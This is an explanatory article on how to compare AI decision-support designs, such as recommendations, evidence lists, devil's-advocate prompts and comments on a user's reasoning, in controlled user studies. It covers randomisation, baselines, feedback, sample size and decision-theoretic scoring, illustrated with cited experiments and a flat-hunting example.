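# Comparing AI Decision-Support Designs in Controlled User Studies

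## Kinds of AI decision support and what a user study can compare

AI decision support is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the final choice to them. Researchers have built and tested it for medical diagnosis, loan approval, bail hearings and many other decisions, mostly where full automation would be too risky and unaided people make serious mistakes. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 100 papers in the field. In the usual arrangement it describes, the AI gives a prediction or recommendation, which the person follows or ignores.

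A decision-support design sets what an AI shows the user, when it shows it, and what the user has to do. Two designs can use the same model and the same facts and still lead people to different decisions.

### One decision, four designs

Suppose Maya has to choose between three flats by Friday. Flat A is ten minutes from her work, but the rent is the most she can afford. Flat B costs less but is forty minutes away. Flat C is large and cheap but above a bar. An AI has access to the listings, the leases and her budget.

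In the first design, recommendation-centric support, the AI recommends flat B and gives its reasons, including that the lease on flat A lets the landlord raise the rent after six months. Maya then accepts or rejects the advice.

The second design lists the evidence for and against each flat without recommending one. The rent clause appears among the points against flat A.

In a third version, the AI waits until Maya has chosen. She picks A, and it gives only the reasons against A, including the rent clause, and suggests that she look at B again. If she had picked B, it would have argued against B.

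In the fourth, Maya first writes down her reasoning: flat A saves her an hour a day, she can just about afford the rent, and she plans to stay two years. The AI then adds comments to her text, without recommending a flat. Beside her sentence about the rent, it notes that the landlord can raise it after six months, which matters because she plans to stay two years.

Maya learns about the clause every time, but its role in her thinking changes from a reason for someone else's answer to a gap in her own argument. The last three designs are forms of reasoning support, which helps the user work toward an answer without giving one.

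Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, built the first three designs for a news-sorting task and called them Recommender, Analyzer and Devil's Advocate. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built the fourth for a study of investment decisions. This list of four is a simplification, because Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers and counted 17 roles that researchers give to language models in decisions. These include second opinion, counterargument and "decision scaffolder" (a model that breaks a decision into steps). Many of the systems they reviewed combine several roles.

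### Backward and forward reasoning

People reason backward when they start from a proposed answer and check it against the facts, and forward when they start from the facts and work toward an answer. If the AI tells Maya to take flat B, she will probably open the listing for B to check the advice, and she may never find out what time the bar under flat C closes.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested designs with airline pilots. It argues that support centered on recommendations pushes people to reason backward from the AI's answer, which may lead them to check too little and to check the wrong things.

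People follow incorrect AI recommendations (overreliance) and reject correct ones (underreliance). For years the standard remedy was to explain how the AI had reached its answer. The results were mixed, apparently because many people do not engage with the explanations. In some experiments, explanations made overreliance worse.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that highly trained users often have a different complaint, that a tool adds work by flagging cases they already know about and gives little help with the hard ones. A recommendation also arrives at the end of a decision, so it doesn't help with earlier stages, such as when a doctor is working out which tests to order. It can also leave out facts the model never had, such as what the patient wants.

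One fix is to keep the AI's recommendation but delay it. Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Zhang and colleagues consider this a push toward forward reasoning, but they note as a weakness that people get no help during the part they do alone.

The best-known proposal for a full replacement is "evaluative AI", from Miller (2023), *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Miller imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against any option you raise, but never supplies an answer. An evaluative tool would behave like Prudence, whereas current tools behave like Bluster, and cognitive forcing only delays their recommendation.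 In Miller's example, a doctor has to identify a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool narrows these to three plausible ones, and the doctor picks which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against.

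The argument is based on how good decision makers work. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This slightly blurs the distinction between forward and backward reasoning, since these trainees also started from an answer and checked it, although the answer was their own and they were trying to disprove it.

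Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller proposes it for medium- and high-stakes decisions where there is time to explore.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a decision-support design that gives evidence for and against each hypothesis. People decided more accurately with it than with recommendations and relied less on the AI, but underreliance was slightly higher.

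A larger experiment with doctors suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the last two formats to protect the doctors' own judgement. Doctors chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI. Among the three formats, only the difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant, and no format differed significantly from no AI.

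When the advice was poor, doctors in the recommendation group tended to pick a treatment one step away from it, and those neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than more distant ones. The result is evidence against any simple rule that less prescriptive advice makes people think better. It does not refute evaluative AI, because a bare list of options is quite different from what Miller had in mind.

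Zhang and colleagues observe that nearly all the studies of recommendations they reviewed used simple, artificial tasks and lay participants, while the alternatives came from work with experts on complicated real decisions. The disappointing results for recommendations and the promising results for the alternatives may therefore reflect differences in tasks and participants as well as designs.

### What makes a study controlled

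A controlled study removes that confusion by changing only the design. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles, each with 16 words and a suggested theme, and asked whether the theme was really there. Each of five groups worked with a different version of the task, called a condition. One group worked without AI, another got a yes-or-no recommendation, a third got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and the other two got a recommendation with extras.

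Participants were randomly assigned to conditions. If they had chosen their own, careful people might have preferred the evidence tools, and their carefulness would have looked like an effect of the tools. Random assignment spreads careful and careless people evenly across the conditions, except for chance differences whose likely size can be estimated statistically.

A trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, shows what a study loses without it. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's diagnostic opinion either before or after forming their own. The two groups scored 85% and 82%, a difference well within chance, and both beat the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources. But that 75% came from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second, given on the same cases a few minutes earlier. Some of that group's improvement may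 have come from taking another look, and the trial cannot separate that from the AI's help.

The task must also be the same in all conditions. Benk and Miller used the same puzzles throughout and prepared the AI's output beforehand, with 70% accuracy, so no group had easier puzzles or a more accurate AI.

Lastly, researchers should fix their measures in advance. A study that records accuracy, speed, confidence, trust and workload gives a favoured design five chances to come out ahead by luck. Many researchers therefore preregister their studies, which means publicly filing the main outcome and planned analysis before they see the data. In the sepsis experiment, five specialists scored every possible treatment before recruitment began, without seeing the AI's output. However, Sivaraman and colleagues reported a simpler outcome in their main text than the one they had registered. Because the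 plan was public, they had to explain the change, and they report that both analyses led to the same conclusions.

In the word puzzles, overall accuracy did not differ between conditions, but people with a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle and people exploring the evidence took 48.5. Accuracy and speed alone favor the recommendation, but Benk and Miller also estimated that recommendations reduced the amount of evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. They call this a hidden bias, though "bias" may be too strong, since people without AI leaned heavily toward "no" and needing less evidence moved them closer to neutral. Whether the shift matters depends on which mistake is worse. If an investigator matching suspects to evidence says "yes" more readily, more people are falsely accused.

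### What field reports and tests of the AI alone leave out

A hospital that introduces an AI tool can observe whether its doctors keep using it and whether it fits into a night shift, which are both hard to learn from a short experiment. But the hospital cannot determine what the same doctors would have decided without the tool or with a different design. Staff, patients and routines change in the meantime, and the doctors who adopt the tool may differ from those who avoid it.

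Testing the AI by itself takes even less work, but the results can be badly misleading. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios and first gave them to three language models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 members of the British public worked through the scenarios, some with one of these models and some with whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than people without one.

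In the transcripts, users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current models might well ask better questions, so the percentages may not apply to them. The finding that still applies is that a model's score when working alone did not predict how well people would do with it.

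People using an AI tool can also do better than the AI alone. In the sepsis experiment, doctors who always followed the recommended treatment would have made an optimal choice in 31.8% of decisions. Someone who tested only the AI would have rejected the tool, even though doctors using it made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions.

### What the studies measure

Researchers compare designs on six main things:

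- Decision quality is how good a decision is by a stated standard, given what the person could know at the time.
- Reliance is how often a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own, a number that, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, does not reveal whether adopting it was right.
- Cognitive effort is the mental work a person puts into the task, as they feel it or as it shows in their behaviour or their body.
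- Reasoning covers the route to the decision, such as which options a person considered and what they checked.
- Integration is how far the AI's input enters and builds on the user's own line of thought.
- New insight is how far that input contains relevant considerations the user had not thought of.

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ma and colleagues' Devil's Advocate is a clear example. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's help, and answered again. The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% for others, while people alone were right about 80% of the time.

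With the weaker AI, people who faced a Devil's Advocate followed its mistakes less often than people who received recommendations. But the Devil's Advocate always objects, even to correct answers, and underreliance went up. Final accuracy was lower than with the Analyzer, which set out evidence for and against each category. With the stronger AI, the Devil's Advocate led to less overreliance than the Analyzer, though an AI that is right 90% of the time errs on only two items out of 20, which provides little data on overreliance. Accuracy with the stronger AI was highest when people received plain recommendations. Participants also found the Devil's Advocate more mentally demanding than the Analyzer when the AI was strong, and they were reluctant to keep working with it at both levels of AI accuracy.

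## Setting up a fair comparison

Random assignment makes the groups in a study comparable, but researchers still have to choose the task, and a design that works better than the alternatives on one task with one AI can do worse when either changes. Lai and colleagues found that papers often give no reason for their choice of task. Many researchers seem to have used whatever data was available. Studies of reoffending are common because two sets of criminal records are popular, while hiring has received little attention, despite public concern, because suitable data is scarce.

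### The task and the participants

Lai and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, the correct answer is what careful people would say, such as whether a photo contains a horse. People already do this well, so AI help that raises their accuracy may only be correcting lapses of attention. In a discovery task, the correct answer depends on events rather than anyone's judgement, such as whether a defendant goes on to reoffend. Unaided people sometimes perform close to chance on these tasks, and an AI may have learned patterns that they would never notice. The news-sorting task that Ma and colleagues used is much closer to emulation, so success on it is weak evidence that a design would help a doctor choose a treatment.

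The stakes also matter, because someone who earns a few dollars for an online study loses almost nothing by following bad advice about a news item. Lai and colleagues found that most of the tasks came from high-stakes fields such as justice and medicine, but the participants were seldom experts in those fields.

A newer problem is that some online participants use AI whether or not the study provides it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes cases ranging from people who use a chatbot to translate the instructions to people who hand the whole study to an AI agent that can operate a browser. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on two recruitment platforms and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk for using language models. The samples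 are small and the detection method can make mistakes, but the gap is too wide to be chance. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) suggests the problem is less common overall, although such submissions routinely pass approval.

This contamination biases the results most when it occurs in the group that is supposed to work without AI. If some of its members consult a strong chatbot, the group's accuracy will probably rise, and every design in the study will look less useful than it is. A tedious design could also drive more people to a chatbot than an easy one, which would distort the comparison between designs.

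### The person alone and the AI alone

A study that compares two designs only with each other can rank them, but both might be worse than no AI. Researchers therefore need to measure how well people do alone. They should also measure how well the AI does alone, which usually takes little extra work.

These two baselines lead to different standards. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Human-AI synergy is harder to achieve because people with AI must also do better than the AI alone.

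*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread). On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. There was no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

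The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One paper in the analysis found both patterns, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, which seems plausible, though their data cannot confirm it.

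The experiments varied so much that the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular tool. The average is also biased slightly downward, because the standard for comparison is the higher of two noisy scores, which luck tends to inflate. This bias matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the findings were similar, with g = 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, so the synergy estimate depends on a small part of the literature, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Peer review is also slow, so many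 of these experiments must have used models well behind the current ones.

Keeping a person involved may be justified even when the synergy score is negative. The law or caution may require a human decision, and a person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent a rare disaster. But researchers need an AI-alone baseline to measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping the person involved.

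### How accurate the AI is

Ma and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy in their news-sorting experiment. They trained a simple model that was 65% accurate and a better one that was 90% accurate, so people working alone, at about 80%, fell between the two. The researchers told participants the accuracy of the model they used.

For each item, a method called LIME estimated which words had pushed the model toward or away from each category. The three roles used these words differently:

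- The Recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The Analyzer showed the words for and against all three categories and marked the two likeliest ones.
- The Devil's Advocate showed only words that counted against the participant's own answer, and marked one alternative to consider.

Each participant worked with one role and one model, which made six groups of a little over 20 people each. Recommendations led to the highest accuracy with the 90% model, but the Analyzer led to the highest accuracy with the 65% model.

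Ma and colleagues conclude that the best role for an AI depends on how good the AI is. Their evidence is better for the strong model than for the weak one. With the weak model, the Analyzer's lead was statistically significant over the Devil's Advocate but not over the Recommender. But people using the weak model followed its mistakes less often with the Analyzer than with recommendations, which supports the conclusion.

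This pattern makes sense because a recommendation pulls people toward the AI's answer, which helps if the AI is better than they are and hurts if it is worse. But the two models also highlighted different words, and participants heard different accuracy figures, so the study cannot separate the effect of a better AI from the effects of better evidence or a more reassuring accuracy figure.

Both models are very weak by today's standards, so the study, taken at face value, suggests that plain recommendations should now win more often. This is probably true for tasks like sorting news, where the AI has all the relevant facts and outperforms the person. But there is also less reason to involve a person in such tasks.

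The results of the experiment depended on how the AI compared with its users, and people bring harder problems to stronger models. An excellent model could still be worse than Maya at judging how much she will come to hate a forty-minute commute. On decisions like hers, the 65% condition may be the more relevant one, even for a strong model. Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could recommend an answer when it is confident and set out the evidence when it is not. They did not test this, and it would work only if the AI's confidence matched how often it was right.

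Strong models also make it harder to study what people do when the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 98% of the time and each participant sees 20 random items, about two-thirds of participants will never see a mistake. Researchers can add mistakes, but then participants are working with a less accurate AI than they would use in real life.

### Practice and outcome feedback

People may do badly with an AI simply because they are new to it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined what chances participants had to learn in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice. Participants received outcome feedback (the correct answer or the result, usually after each decision) in only 10 of the 74 studies.

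Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers:

| Results included | Number of results | Estimated synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

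Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn when an explanation indicates a reliable answer. Without feedback, a fluent explanation for a wrong answer may be as persuasive as one for a right answer.

The estimates are quite uncertain. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so positive synergy is only a tendency, and it comes from 24 results in a handful of papers. When there are explanations, feedback makes an estimated difference of 0.60, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.94.

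A bigger weakness is that the comparison is between studies. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the pattern did not change. But with only 10 feedback studies, such checks can't rule out many other explanations.

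Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They asked people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made their predictions alone, then saw the AI's predictions and could revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, an explanation of the model in general, or an explanation of the particular prediction, and to receive either outcome feedback or none. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 people and then 711.

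Feedback made people move further toward the AI's prediction, and explanations had no reliable effect. Feedback reduced people's errors in the first experiment, but not significantly in the second. It worked no better with explanations than without them, which is the most important result for Berger and colleagues' idea.

Trust rose more than accuracy partly because feedback also made people erratic. The share of predictions that went past the AI's number rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it doubled to nearly 7%. After the AI predicted poorly for one couple, people tended to go against it on later ones.

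This result counts against a general rule that explanations need feedback to work, and a randomised experiment deserves more weight than a pattern across ten studies. But it isn't decisive. Whether two strangers want to meet again is partly luck, so one couple's decision is weak evidence of whether the AI's reasoning was sound, and participants saw only a dozen couples. Feedback might help more in a task where a wrong answer is clearly a mistake, so the best next step is to repeat the experiment on such a task.

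Whether a study should give participants feedback depends on the decisions it is meant to represent. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but Maya will never find out how she would have liked flat B. A study of flat-hunting that gave feedback would measure a kind of learning that real flat-hunters don't get. Practice rounds are easier to justify, because a recommendation needs no training but an evidence tool with several tabs does. Without practice, the tool may do worse in the study because it is unfamiliar.

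### Bundled differences

Suppose a study compares two of the designs from Maya's case. One group sees the AI's recommendation straight away. The other writes down its reasoning first, then gets the AI's comments on it, and makes better decisions. The comments may have helped, but so may the writing or the delay before the AI's output appeared. Because all three differed between the groups, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

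The solution is to add groups that differ in fewer ways:

| One group | Another group | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation straight away | Writing, then recommendation | Writing first, with the delay it causes |
| Writing, then recommendation | Writing, then AI comments | Comments instead of a recommendation |
| Writing, no AI | Writing, then AI comments | The AI's comments |

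If people who write without any AI do as well as people who get AI comments, a blank text box would have been enough. To separate the effect of writing from the effect of the delay, the researchers could add a group that waits, without writing, before seeing the recommendation.

Ma and colleagues' three roles differ in several features at once. Unlike the Recommender, the Analyzer leaves out the answer, covers all three categories and marks two options instead of one. The Devil's Advocate also changes its content according to what the user has said. The experiment is a fair test of the three roles as built, but it can't show which of these features made a role succeed or fail.

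Research on explanations shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that benefit came from the prediction. They outperformed people who saw only the prediction by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

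Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear randomisation, participants dropped after assignment and selective reporting. The estimated benefit of adding an explanation was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The 0.28 is uncertain because it comes from only four studies, but the trend is what one would expect if careless methods were inflating the results. The trend did not appear in the comparison with no help at all, where low-risk studies reported the larger benefit. Perhaps careless methods distort that result less because the effect is larger.

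In *AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks and their AI. Haag's estimate is better evidence of what explanations add because it comes from comparing groups within the same experiments.

An overall score can also hide the effect of an added element. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw either an AI's prediction alone or a prediction with an explanation from a language model. Accuracy hardly changed, but explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Adding the explanation also added a delay, because it appeared word by word and people had to wait for it to finish.

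Ahn and colleagues used a factorial design, with every kind of explanation appearing both with and without feedback. Such a design can show whether two elements work differently together than apart. It needs a larger sample, because detecting such an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

Some elements cannot be separated. For example, an AI can't comment on reasoning that the user has never expressed. A hospital choosing between two finished products may also only want to know which one works better, and a bundled comparison is enough for that. But such a comparison doesn't show that any one feature made the difference.

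### One design each, or all of them

Each participant uses only one design in a between-subjects study and all of them in a within-subjects study. A within-subjects study lets researchers compare each person's results across designs, instead of comparing different people who may vary in skill at the task. This removes a lot of noise, so a smaller study can reach the same precision.

Having each participant use both designs also creates problems. People remember their first answer when they face the same decision again, so researchers need two equally hard sets of decisions and should swap which set goes with which design. People also get better with practice and then get tired. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, where half of the participants start with one design and half with the other, so that practice and fatigue affect both designs equally.

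Counterbalancing does not fix carry-over that is stronger in one direction. Someone who has written out their reasoning for ten decisions may keep thinking that way after switching to plain recommendations, which would make recommendations look better than they are, while someone who starts with recommendations has no such habit to carry over. Haag left within-subjects studies out of the meta-analysis because of learning and carry-over.

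Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only the first design each person used. But this gives up the main advantage of a within-subjects study and usually leaves too few people for a clear answer. Carry-over is a particular danger when a design is supposed to change how people think, so it is generally safer to test reasoning support between subjects if researchers can recruit enough people.

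### How many people a study needs

Before recruiting, researchers should decide on the smallest effect they want to detect. A common standard is 80% power, meaning the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. The usual significance test is two-sided at 5%, so when there is no effect, it gives a false positive one time in twenty.

Under these standards, and with *d* as the size of the effect in standard deviations, the approximate numbers are:

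- within-subjects: 7.85 / *d*² people in total
- between-subjects: 15.7 / *d*² people in each group

For an effect of 0.3, the first formula gives a sample size of 87, or about 90 after a small correction. The second gives about 175 people per group, or 350 in total for two designs.

The two versions of *d* use different scales. Between subjects, 0.3 means 0.3 of the spread in people's scores. Within subjects, it means 0.3 of the spread in the differences between each person's two scores. The two spreads are equal when the correlation between a person's scores under the two designs is 0.5. The correlation is higher when people who do well with one design nearly always do well with the other. An effect of 0.3 on the between-subjects scale needs about 37 people within subjects if the correlation is 0.8, and about 140 if it is 0.2.

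A within-subjects study with 21 people can reliably detect only standardized effects of about 0.64 or more. Smaller effects will sometimes reach significance by luck. The measured effect has to be at least 0.46 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction exaggerates it by at least half. Similar exaggeration may be present in the wider literature, since Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone.

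With just over 20 people per group, Ma and colleagues had 80% power only for differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and correcting for tests of several pairs of roles raised that threshold further. The lack of a significant difference between the Analyzer and the Recommender with the weak model is therefore not evidence that the two were equally good. Ma and colleagues name the small sample as their main limitation.

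Having each person make more decisions also helps, because a score based on 20 items is noisy. Someone whose true accuracy is 80% will often score anywhere from 70% to 90%. But extra items cannot make up for having few participants, since people also differ in ability and in how they respond to a design.

Detecting very small effects requires very large samples. A between-subjects study would need about 1,940 people in each group to detect the effect of 0.09 that Haag estimated for adding an explanation.

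## Measuring decision quality

Most studies score decisions by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. This works for sorting news items, where the text determines the correct answer, but less well when chance affects the outcome, because a good decision can turn out badly. Someone who declines a bet at terrible odds has decided well, even if the bet would have won.

Over many decisions the luck mostly averages out, but accuracy has other weaknesses. It counts every mistake as equally bad, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It also doesn't show how well anyone could have done with the same information. If perfect use of a forecast produces the right answer 80% of the time, someone who scores 78% has almost no room to improve.

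### Taking luck out of the score

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, judge a decision by what the person could know when making it. They break a decision problem into parts and illustrate them with someone who is deciding whether to book a flight:

- The uncertain state is the fact that matters and that nobody knows yet, here whether the flight will be delayed.
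- The signal is what the person sees, such as the flight's details and an AI's prediction.
- The prior is how likely a delay is before the person sees the signal.
- The action is the choice, to book or not to book.
- The scoring rule gives a payoff for each pair of action and state.

The researcher also needs to know how signals and states go together, for instance how often the AI predicts a delay for flights that leave on time. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of each state after the person has seen the signal:

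chance of a state, given the signal = P(signal and state together) / P(signal)

The normative decision is the action with the highest expected score. An action's expected score is its payoff in each state times the probability of that state, summed over all states.

Hullman and colleagues use these payoffs, which punish booking a delayed flight most heavily:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
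|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If *p* is the chance of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 0.5 − 1.5*p*. Not booking is worth −0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*, or −0.5 + 1.3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/2.8, so booking is better when the chance of a delay is below about 36%.

When a flight has a 30% chance of being late, booking is worth 0.05 on average and not booking is worth −0.11, so everyone who understands the problem should book. But three in ten of these flights will be late, and a researcher who judged decisions by their outcomes would wrongly count booking as a mistake each time.

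The prior affects the normative decision more than people tend to expect. Suppose that 10% of flights are late and that the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. Out of 1,000 flights, it correctly predicts a delay for 80 of the 100 late ones and wrongly predicts one for 180 of the 900 punctual ones. Only 80 of its 260 warnings are right, or 31%, so the normative decision is to book despite the warning. If 20% of flights are late, half of the warnings are right, and the normative decision is to heed them. A participant who knows only that the AI is "80% accurate" can't tell which case applies.

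Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical study that leaves out information participants need to decide well. Participants make 20 booking decisions and lose 50 cents for each mistake. They know the AI is 80% accurate and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but the researchers don't tell them how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence figure refers to. Participants who also see explanations follow the AI's wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance. Hullman and colleagues object that the researchers have no basis for calling these choices faulty, because participants could not have worked out when to follow the AI. The researchers could fix this by giving the probability that each particular prediction is correct, or by showing participants a set of past flights with predictions and outcomes before they start.

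A defined problem also lets researchers calculate the best average score people could achieve. With the payoffs in the table and 20% of flights late, someone who always made the normative decision would average 0.33 per flight. Someone with perfect foresight would average 0.56, but that is an unfair benchmark because people can't reach it with the information available to them. Someone who booked every flight without looking at the AI would average 0.20, so the AI's predictions can add at most 0.13 per flight.

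When only 10% of flights are late, the best choice is to book every time, so no decision-support design built on these predictions could improve anyone's score. Hullman and colleagues recommend simulating an ideal decision-maker before recruiting participants, which would quickly reveal this problem.

### Four ways to fall short

Return to the case where 20% of flights are late and the AI predicts a delay. The chance of a delay is 50%, so booking is worth −0.25 and not booking is worth 0.15. A participant who books gives up 0.40 points on average. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of such losses:

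- Prior loss comes from wrong background beliefs. The participant thinks that only 10% of flights are late.
- Receiver loss comes from failing to take in the signal. The participant overlooks or misreads the AI's prediction.
- Updating loss comes from combining the two badly. The participant knows the prior and has seen the prediction, but revises their estimate too little.
- Optimization loss comes from choosing the wrong action for one's beliefs. The participant correctly puts the chance at 50% and books anyway, through a slip or because they haven't worked out which option pays more.

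Each source of loss calls for a different improvement. A clearer display would help someone who misread the prediction, but not someone who read it correctly and misjudged the payoffs. The booking alone doesn't show which mistake a participant made, so the study needs extra questions. If a participant puts the chance of a delay at 50% and still books, the loss comes from misjudging the payoffs. If they put it at 20%, asking what the AI predicted will show whether they saw the warning.

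Participants can also misunderstand the task, which can produce any of the four losses. Every test for a bias therefore partly tests whether participants understood the instructions.

Studies that pay participants for accurate probability estimates need to choose the penalty for errors carefully. Suppose a participant believes that the chance of a delay is 30%, and the penalty is the distance between their answer and the outcome, counting a delay as 1 and no delay as 0. The average penalty is 0.42 for answering honestly but only 0.30 for answering 0%, so a participant who follows the incentive will look very overconfident. If the penalty is the square of that distance, known as the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest answer and still 0.30 for 0%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because no other answer has a lower average penalty than the honest one.

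### How many studies meet the standard

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021 from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, participants faced uncertain questions with correct answers, and all 39 found some fault with people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. The papers for another 4 were too vague to tell whether participants had enough information.

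Only 7 of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their decisions. At least 14 paid a flat fee, which left participants to guess how much each kind of mistake mattered. Even the studies that gave enough information rarely compared participants' scores with the best attainable score. In some studies, researchers told participants how accurate the model had been on other data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

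Two of the researchers split the studies between them and discussed the hard cases. As a result, many studies had only one judge. The audit also predates the surge in studies on language models. Still, changing a few verdicts would not change the overall finding, since at least 25 of the 39 studies fell short.

Those studies can still show whether an AI affects accuracy. If a randomised experiment finds that people with an AI are more accurate than people without one, the AI caused the difference, whatever participants knew about the payoffs. But the researchers can't conclude that the less accurate group was reasoning badly.

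### Decisions whose probabilities nobody knows

Maya's choice of flat has no known payoffs. Nobody knows how likely the landlord is to raise the rent, and only Maya can judge how much that would matter. A researcher could invent a version of her choice with fixed probabilities and points for each outcome, but participants would then be playing a game that only resembles flat-hunting.

Hullman and colleagues accept that experiments teach researchers about artificial worlds. But they argue that leaving out the payoffs makes an experiment no more realistic, since participants will then guess what the researchers want, and their guesses will differ.

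Their other main example shows that a complete description isn't enough either. Participants see election forecasts, are assigned a party and win 25 cents whenever its candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free, but the simulation ignores their votes. The researchers conclude that an animated forecast leads to better voting decisions, because votes respond more to how close the race is. But voting doesn't affect the outcome, so no decision is better than any other. Charging 25 cents to vote would make never voting the right answer, but the study would then mostly measure whether participants noticed that their votes don't count.

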